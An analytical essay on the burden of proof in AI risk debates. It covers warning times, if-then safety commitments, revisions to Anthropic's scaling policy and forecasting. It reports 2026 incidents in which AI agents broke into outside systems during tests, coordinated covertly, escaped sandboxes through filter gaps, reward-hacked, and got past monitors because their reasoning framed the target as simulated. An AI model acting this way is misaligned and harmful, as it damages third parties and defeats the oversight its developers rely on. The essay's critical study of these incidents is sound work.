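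Some of Pinker's objections to doom scenarios concern what an AI could do, and others concern what it would want. He says that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. The record so far counts against this claim. Alexander points out that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. Pinker also says that an AI can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, which would slow it down however clever it was. AI's successes in mathematics do little to weaken this objection, because proving a theorem takes no experiments. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Pinker and the podcast host Michael Shermer (2026) discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. That question is about what an AI would want, so a sceptic who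 was badly wrong about GPT-4 could still be right about it.

### The critics' own assumptions

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had a short answer to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer: "don't build one." Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind such remarks as a "checkpoints" argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints, such as the decision to build it, the loss of human control over the resources it needs, and its access to weapons of mass destruction.
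2. At each checkpoint people can intervene.
3. So people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

The conclusion is about what people are able to do, so a critic who wants to show that AI will stay safe has to add that people will notice when they have reached a checkpoint and will agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works there.) They dismiss the later checkpoints because a superintelligence, being better than people at nearly everything, could talk or hack its way past them. Critics can fairly object that this part of the case rests more on the definition of superintelligence than on evidence.

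Swoboda and colleagues also object to a way that sceptics can protect a claim from counterexamples, a move that usually draws complaints when advocates make it. Some critics argue that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, so people should work on those and need not spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. As a counterexample, the paper describes researchers who work independently and each behave sensibly, but whose results combine into something dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. If defenders answer every counterexample this way, the claim becomes "trivially true" and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

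### Evidence before regulation

In politics, the dispute over the burden of proof has mostly been about the phrase "evidence-based policy". In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harms. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted a surge in such calls and read many of them as implying that policy should not address catastrophic risks until researchers know more.

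Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence is a choice with its own downsides. Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to release. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented harm leaves no evidence until it happens.

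They illustrate this last point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. By a rough calculation, nine safe flights in a row would happen 69% of the time if the chance of disaster were 1 in 25 per flight, and 99% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is about 0.7, so the safe flights were some evidence that the shuttle was safe, but not enough to justify ignoring engineers' warnings.

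Casper and colleagues also set Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is embarrassing, but it proves less than they suggest. Tobacco companies disputed evidence that already existed, whereas the two sides here disagree about whether comparable evidence exists for an AI catastrophe. An honest person faced with thin evidence would also ask for more.

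The positive proposal from Casper and colleagues is stronger. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list fifteen goals for such rules. Demanding proof before adopting these rules makes little sense, since the rules would help provide it. The demand makes much more sense for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, in one of the calls that Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence specifically for "highly committal policy". The two camps are therefore closer on this point than their slogans suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) moved the official argument in the same direction by counting prediction and historical experience, as well as observed harm, as evidence for policy.

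Others would reverse the burden, so that those who promote a technology must first show that its benefits justify its spread. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes this precautionary alternative and finds that policy reports from US states rarely considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. But if decisive evidence is out of reach, as Kovarik and colleagues suspect, whichever side carries the whole burden will lose, and the question will be decided without anyone having learned anything about AI.

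### From "very uncertain" to "probably fine"

Some people treat uncertainty as evidence of safety, reasoning that things will be fine because nobody can predict what AI will do. In 2023 Alexander named this inference the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He asked readers to imagine an alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, but they wouldn't conclude that it was harmless.

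Suppose someone finds three accounts of AI equally credible, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% in the first, 5% in the second and 30% in the third. The average is 11.7%. This person is very uncertain, but it would be a mistake to act on the lowest figure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, take a more careful position. As Casper and colleagues quote them, they say that estimating the probability of such a risk is "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate it, and they advise policymakers not to act on speculative estimates. But a government that turns down a precaution is also relying on an estimate, because it is treating the danger as too unlikely to justify acting.

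The converse error is to conclude from great uncertainty that doom is likely or that a drastic remedy is justified. One forum participant argued that uncertainty is enough to make stopping AI progress rational, but people are also uncertain about whether a halt would hold, what would be lost and whether anyone would use the time well. People also can't derive a probability of extinction from ignorance alone, because the result depends on how they divide up the possible outcomes. Someone who splits the future evenly between "extinction" and "no extinction" gets 50%, while someone who splits it evenly between extinction, permanent loss of control and neither gets 33%, even if both know the same facts about AI.

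### Sharing the burden

Even if neither side can prove its case, each can still have obligations to the other. Advocates of early preparation would have to say which results they expect from systems weaker than superintelligence, and how these differ from what sceptics expect. The evidence would have to concern the step from capable AI to AI that people cannot control. AI progress in mathematics would not be enough, since many sceptics now expect that too. Advocates would also have to show that the measure they want is likely to work, with better evidence for more burdensome measures.

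Sceptics would need to provide evidence that the checkpoints work. They could show that developers usually recognise a dangerous ability before releasing a system that has it, and that companies have stopped when stopping cost them money. A sceptic who argues that AI's abilities are limited should say where the limit is, so that others can check whether AI passes it.

Advocates already have a draft of one such commitment. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2025, proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". Valentine worried that human-level AI might always seem imminent, and admitted not knowing how to define the condition precisely. After the mathematical results of 2026, it is hard to imagine anyone saying in 2028 that nothing has changed, but the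 change would show only that AI has become more capable. In a better version, both sides would also agree now on some misbehaviour that advocates expect by 2028 and sceptics do not.

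## Whether danger becomes visible in time

"By the time it is visible it will be too late" is a claim about how long a warning lasts, so real incidents can count for or against it. The warning time, W, begins with the first convincing sign, and a sign may be visible for a long while before it convinces anyone. Let V be the interval between the first visible sign and the harm, and let R be the time that the people who could act need to recognise the sign for what it is. Then

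W = V − R.

If a sign of danger appears twelve months before the harm and people take eight months to accept it, they have four months left to act. If they take more than twelve months, they accept it only after the damage. A warning can therefore be too short either because the sign appears late or because people are slow to accept it.

### The case for a short warning

Yudkowsky's best-known argument on the subject is mostly about R. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. A fire alarm is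 weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects many warning signs before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because every sign will be open to argument.

He adds that even insiders misjudge how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Two famous mistakes don't show how often insiders are wrong, and both concern the arrival of a technology rather than its dangers. The dangers can come later, as they did with aeroplanes, which surprised almost everyone in 1903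 but took years to become weapons.

Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end", so that people could respectably say AGI was perhaps ten years off. That makes his view testable. By September 2026, Hubinger and the UN human rights chief were both publicly warning about AI without much embarrassment. If AGI is still far away in 2036, respectable opinion will have shifted much earlier than he expected.

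However, a concern can become respectable without leading people to act. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), which responds to the essay, found very little evidence that people coordinate well ahead of a risk when nothing makes it common knowledge, and cited COVID-19 as a counterexample to the claim that they do.

V might be short too, if AI's abilities jump. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested how this could happen without a sudden breakthrough. Suppose that full human ability requires three traits and early systems have only one. By the time a later system acquires the third, developers have probably pushed the first two well past the human level, so the first AI with all three is already superhuman at most things. The same unevenness could cause early accidents, since a system with one superhuman trait and poor judgement can do visible damage.

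Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that alignment must work on the first critical try does not depend on danger appearing late, because even after a long warning the methods would face conditions that nobody had tested. *Irretrievability*, an essay defending the claim, compares this to the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked through a valve during the journey and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a valve on the ground, but such a test does not include eleven months in space, and nobody could repair the probe after launch. The example shows that such projects are fragile, but other probes have worked first time, so failure is not inevitable.

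### The reply from continuity

Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, is hard to switch off but cannot take over the world. They also imagine people engineering their descendants to be cleverer over many generations. Those descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else easily, but there would be many chances along the way to notice problems and adjust. As evidence from AI itself, they cite OpenAI's models, which they say became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, also argues that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

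Yudkowsky and Soares compared slowly improving AI to captive dragons that, however slowly they grow, will "look at each other and nod and then roast you" once mature. Barnett and colleagues fairly object that nobody knows how slow growth would affect the taming of dragons, because dragons don't exist. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* made the point better without dragons, arguing that even gradual progress has to move from failures that people can learn from to failures that kill the observer, and that the lessons from the first kind must still apply to the second.

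Continuity is a good argument that V will be long, but a weaker argument that repairs made on the last AI that cannot win will hold on the first that can. That depends on how much changes between the two, and the change from one generation to the next can be large even when progress is smooth. If ability doubles with each generation, for example, each new generation adds as much ability as all previous progress had produced.

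A hostile AI might also hide until it was strong enough, which would shorten V. But waiting is risky for the AI because its developers may retrain or replace it, and an AI that acts too early would fail in public. *Preparing for a warning shot* cites the retraining and replacement of models, and their uneven abilities, as reasons to doubt the old assumption that misalignment would stay hidden until catastrophe.

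### What became visible in 2026

The best evidence so far comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks by acting on computers. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing the agents' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

| Agents | When | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–12 July | Ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July |
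| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | Copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Anthropic, 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Anthropic, 24 July |
| Anthropic research model | April or later | Broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real | Anthropic, 24 July |
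| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic, August |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to measure how much warning there was. On 12 May an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for others on a shared internal system, and on 26 May one reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity took down the shared system. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the notes, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents were back online and leaving messages again. The leaders handling the outage had not understood what the messages meant. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. Its staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

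Counting from 26 May, V was 46 days and R was 54, so W was minus eight days. There was no shortage of signs. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, describes the growing misbehaviour as "not that hidden". OpenAI later found that monitoring software like the kind it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests.

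Outsiders have checked only part of this chronology. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an AI evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists the period it covers as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, when staff first saw the signs.

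OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found the three incidents described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). It told the victims on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. A fourth case, from January, turned up only in August, about seven months later. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that a later search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

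The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during its own tests. In September OpenAI confirmed an incident on a German wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that the company had kept the incident quiet for weeks. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

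### Evidence for danger, and against silence

These incidents help one part of the early-preparation argument and hurt another. An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Someone gives a probability of 0.50 to AI being safe, 0.25 to its being dangerous in a way that shows early, and 0.25 to its being dangerous in a way that stays hidden until too late. Suppose that a summer like that of 2026 has a probability of 0.1 if AI is safe, 0.6 if the danger shows early and 0.1 if it stays hidden. The total probability of such a summer is

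0.50 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.225.

After the breaches, the probability of danger has risen from 0.50 to about 0.78, but the probability of hidden danger has fallen from 0.25 to 0.11. An advocate who cites the breaches as proof of danger should therefore become less confident that danger stays hidden.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this result without changing their argument to fit it. On their page *Will there be warning shots?*, they say that a superintelligence would give no warning, that clear disasters will almost certainly come from much weaker AI, and that people should react to the warnings they already have. So they too expect signs, but they doubt that the signs will persuade people or teach them enough to handle a superintelligence.

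### Whether the incidents resemble the feared event

The resemblance is close in some ways. At OpenAI, agents that should have been isolated from one another divided up work, shared what they had stolen and kept going after some of them recognised that they were attacking a real company. Other agents refused to take part. In its four cases, Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Neither company's account suggests that an AI wanted power for its own sake or that people could not stop it.

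How much this difference matters depends on the catastrophe scenario. The breaches provide little evidence about an AI that secretly plans and waits, but more about the book's scenario, in which AI kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else. OpenAI (2026), in its first announcement, described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test problem and willing to go to extremes for a narrow goal. These models are still far less powerful than the AI in the book, and stealing data is far less extreme than killing everyone.

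The cause was also familiar. OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Its example is a decade-old program that circled in a boat-racing game collecting targets instead of finishing the race. By that reckoning V was about ten years. Barnett and colleagues deserve some credit for naming reward hacking, in November 2025, among the most plausible future risks on the grounds that it had precedents. But ten years of noticing and patching had not removed it, which counts against their confidence in patching. Some faults may need more lead time than even a very long warning provides.

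Anthropic had a similar experience. It blames its incidents on recklessness and on biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. It had seen milder forms of both, but its pre-release checks "did not warn us" that anything this severe was present. Anthropic also found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An AI trying to deceive its monitors would presumably be harder to catch.

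### Whether anyone acted

A warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that alerts people to a larger danger. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some observers were using the term within two days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI later adopted the phrase. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action, and says it is quite plausible that none will.

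OpenAI responded by locking away the model chiefly responsible, pausing some training and extending its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), within a month the company built software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These lead times of weeks are much shorter than the six years used as an example earlier, but they are for containment and monitoring, which engineers already know how to build. Neither company has found a way to fix the underlying behaviour.

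The political response is harder to attribute to the warning. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the Hugging Face breach as an example, but the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the breach, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's reporting duty also exempts events during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the breach. In September, Infosecurity Magazine relayed a report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute. Six weeks' warning is plenty of time to switch on a monitor, but it doesn't help with a law that takes two years.

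### What a long enough warning would look like

Companies could record V, R and L for every serious incident and let outsiders check the figures. Warning is long enough when V exceeds R + L, which is the same as W exceeding L. Several observations over the next few years would support the optimistic view:

- Developers' own monitors catch most serious misbehaviour before it reaches anyone outside, and later searches of old records find few cases that the monitors missed.
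- R shrinks from weeks or months to hours, and stays short as models become more capable.
- A repair made after one incident still works on the next two or three generations of models, including in disguised tests.
- Harm grows in small steps, so that each new worst case is only somewhat worse than the last.
- Governments finish at least one safeguard between the first sign of a danger and the harm it was meant to prevent.

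Sceptics who expect a long middle stage should be willing to predict most of these. Advocates who expect short warning should predict the reverse, such as a breach far worse than any earlier one, in which investigators with full access find no prior warning signs. The first item went badly in 2026. Most of the second is still unresolved, and Anthropic's finding that its newer models behave better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident is only a weak start on the third.

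Nielsen (2024) notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a strong enough argument for an existential risk would probably lead people to avert it. Similarly, when people heed a warning, there is no harm from which to measure V. Investigators would have to estimate what would have happened if the warning had been ignored, for example by letting a copy of the model continue in a sealed simulation. Without such estimates, the record would consist mostly of warnings that failed to prevent harm.

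## Milestones and if-then commitments

One reply to the unfalsifiability charge is for advocates to name in advance an observation and the measure that should follow it, instead of saying "prepare for the worst." Otherwise, people can waste a warning by arguing about what they have seen. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place. These commitments are meant to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. In a follow-up on which capabilities should serve as tripwires, Karnofsky (2024) included a promise to delay deployment if necessary.

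In June 2023, Andreessen asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed nine companies whose policies contained capability thresholds, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

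### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard, a deadline and someone who decides whether the developer has complied. OpenAI's framework has all five, though some are vague.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

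The test combines internal evaluations with expert judgement. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a start-up, rely much more on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement, but it may be harder to tell how much danger a given score indicates.

The deadline depends on the model's progress rather than a date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For one with Critical capability, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. The company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is safe enough. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

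### A worked example

For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if, roughly, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Someone has to turn "meaningful" into a number before anyone can test whether a model has reached the threshold.

In a hypothetical trial, a company recruits 100 volunteers with some training in biology and gives them harmless laboratory tasks about as difficult as the dangerous ones. Half can use only the internet, and the other half also get a version of the new model that does not refuse dangerous questions. The company announces beforehand that the threshold is a 20-point rise in the percentage who succeed. It will switch on its safeguards unless the 95% confidence interval for the rise lies wholly below 20 points.

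| Succeeded without the model | Succeeded with the model | Estimated rise | 95% interval | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 2 points | −10 to 14 | Off |
| 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 12 points | −2 to 26 | On |
| 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 40 points | 24 to 56 | On |

The safeguards might be filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who gets access, and better protection against theft of the model. After the first result, the company releases the model without these safeguards. After the third, it has good evidence that the model is over the threshold.

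In the middle result, the best estimate is below the threshold, but the trial was too small to rule out a rise of 20 points. With 200 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 5 and 19 points, and the safeguards would stay off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can meet it by running a better test.

### How far this answers the charge

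The example is a reply to the complaint that the early-preparation argument could justify any restriction. Someone who accepts only this commitment has agreed to one set of safeguards, which the company has to impose only if a model gives novices a lot of help.

The commitment does less to make the argument testable, because observations cannot refute a promise, just as they cannot refute advice. If every model up to 2040 stays below the threshold, an advocate who never said when a model would cross it can still say that the danger is coming.

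Critics who accept such a commitment also concede that some early preparation is needed, because the company has to design the trial before it needs the result and has to know how to build the filters. This preparation is a much smaller burden than halting AI development.

### Thresholds reached in 2025 and 2026

Companies' models have since reached several thresholds, or come so close that the companies could not tell whether they had. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established this. In June OpenAI said that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and described stronger safeguards and wider testing. By December the company was assuming that new models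 could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025).

If a developer assumes that every new model is over the threshold, it will apply the safeguards whatever the tests show. A critic could reasonably say that the commitment has then become unfalsifiable in practice. The assumption may still be correct, since each generation of models usually has the capabilities of the one before. But the developer can only show this by continuing to run tests that could show a model is below the threshold.

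In the most important case so far, the suspicion proved correct. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. After 25 days of further testing, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model.

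OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Sceptics who trust developers to stop at checkpoints can cite this as a case in which one did, despite the disruption to its training. But the framework wasn't the only reason, because OpenAI was also reacting to its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July.

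The breach exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, only High, so the framework did not require safeguards for it during internal testing. In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the breach the company's most severe incident.

### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the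 cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

The pause resulted partly from an existing commitment. OpenAI had already designated Astra as Critical, so it needed sufficient safeguards while developing the model. Its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it. Having found a flaw in a required safeguard, OpenAI had good reason to stop under its own rules.

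But OpenAI improvised much of its response. It stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, according to its report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause officially dates from 20 September, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision to halt development on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed separate incidents involving government websites. OpenAI promised to check that the gap was closed and to attack its own system again before resuming. It also said it would wait until it was "confident" of having additional safeguards, a condition no outsider could verify.

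The company was still writing its rules during the pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published on 28 September, offered early guidelines and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) followed on 18 November. 日本時事新聞 reports these rules, among others:

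- OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation.
- If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, software stops the work and calls security staff.
- A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system fails, the output of frontier research models stops as well.
- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak.

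Under the second rule, an escape like the one in September would trigger a stated measure without anyone having to decide. The 35-second limit would have saved less time, because it starts when the order to halt is given, and most of the delay in September came after a person had begun to investigate.

### Safeguards that cannot wait for the trigger

An if-then commitment fails if the safeguard takes longer to build than the time between the trigger and the harm. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* says that one more breakthrough could put AGI within a few months of training, and concludes that regulation has to exist before then. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* objects that with such plans, you "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

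The natural remedy is to put the trigger earlier. Suppose that a dangerous capability doubles every d months and a safeguard takes L months to build. The trigger then has to be no higher than

2^(−L/d) × the dangerous level.

If the capability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year to build, the trigger should be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level, which developers could probably measure. If the safeguard takes six years, the trigger should be set at 1/262,144 of the dangerous level, where no test would find anything notable. Committing to start when X is observed then amounts to committing to start now. Real capabilities do not grow this regularly, but milestones suit safeguards that engineers can build in weeks or months better than those that may take many years.

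Tests of finished models also come too late for safeguards to protect the training that produced them. OpenAI, for example, could judge Astra only once it had a model capable enough to test. A developer would have to forecast a Critical result, or test often during training, to have safeguards ready at the start.

Karnofsky's promise to delay is a partial solution. If a developer stops at the threshold, a safeguard that takes a long time to build can still be ready before the harm occurs, but the developer has to wait for it. In September that wait was eleven days. It could be years if the missing safeguard is a way to align superintelligence, for which Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan. The company's competitors may continue development during a wait that long.

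The objection is right that milestones shift the dispute to where the trigger should be set. This is still an improvement, because people can gather evidence about how fast a capability grows and how long a familiar safeguard takes to build. But when nobody knows how to build a safeguard, the original disagreement about whether to start now remains.

### Thresholds that companies can move

A company that sets its own threshold can later change it. The revision history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best public record of how this happens.

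| Effective date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | First version |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Rewritten after a year's experience |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Clarified which thresholds would require more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
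| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Kept the main structure of 3.0 |

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security commitment excludes, and called the change a minor revision. The commitment had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Defending a company against its own skilled employees is very hard, so the change may have been a sensible correction. But Anthropic narrowed the commitment shortly before having to meet it, so it can't expect outsiders to trust that this was the reason.

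The rewrite of February 2026 went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. An earlier edition of the policy had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", but the contents list of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such heading. Most of that list covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, while the safety levels and commitments related to competitors are in separate appendices. The list in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the same in these respects. The missing heading suggests that the company now relies less on a fixed rule and more on its judgement in each report, though it does not prove that Anthropic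 would never hold back a model.

Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked in this "voluntary framework" and fix its shortcomings. One shortcoming was that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than the company expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic had already stopped relying on threshold assessments alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. Such a report can describe a danger more fully than a yes-or-no threshold can, and version 3.0 provides for external reviewers. But if-then commitments were attractive as an answer to the charge mainly because they said in advance what finding would oblige the company to stop, and that is harder to do with a report.

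*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* claims that the standard has slipped across the whole field. It imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause AI development if, among other triggers, models showed behaviour that looked deceptive or misaligned, and points out that models have since met or nearly met all the triggers. Nobody made that promise, and anyone who writes the triggers after seeing the results can choose ones that have already been met. It is still reasonable to worry that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and recording thresholds in advance is the best way to check whether this has happened.

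Revisions can be legitimate. OpenAI's rules of November 2026 were stricter than those they replaced, and a company that could never correct a badly placed threshold would be stuck with it. A developer could make its revisions more credible by applying any looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to test, and by letting an outside body approve the change. Legal duties also give some protection, because a company cannot release itself from them by editing its own policy. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

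## Forecasting questions and prediction markets

A company can promise to act if its models reach a threshold without saying how likely that is. An advocate who gives a probability that the models will reach it by a certain date takes a further risk, because people can later compare the forecast with what happened. Making such forecasts is the most direct way to answer critics who ask what would count against the argument for preparing early.

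### How people score a forecast

A scorable question has a resolution rule, which a judge uses to decide what counts as "yes". In December 2021, for example, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The rule had to define an invasion because Russia had already held Crimea for seven years. By 15 December, the site's forecasters together put the chance at 34%. Their estimate reached 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

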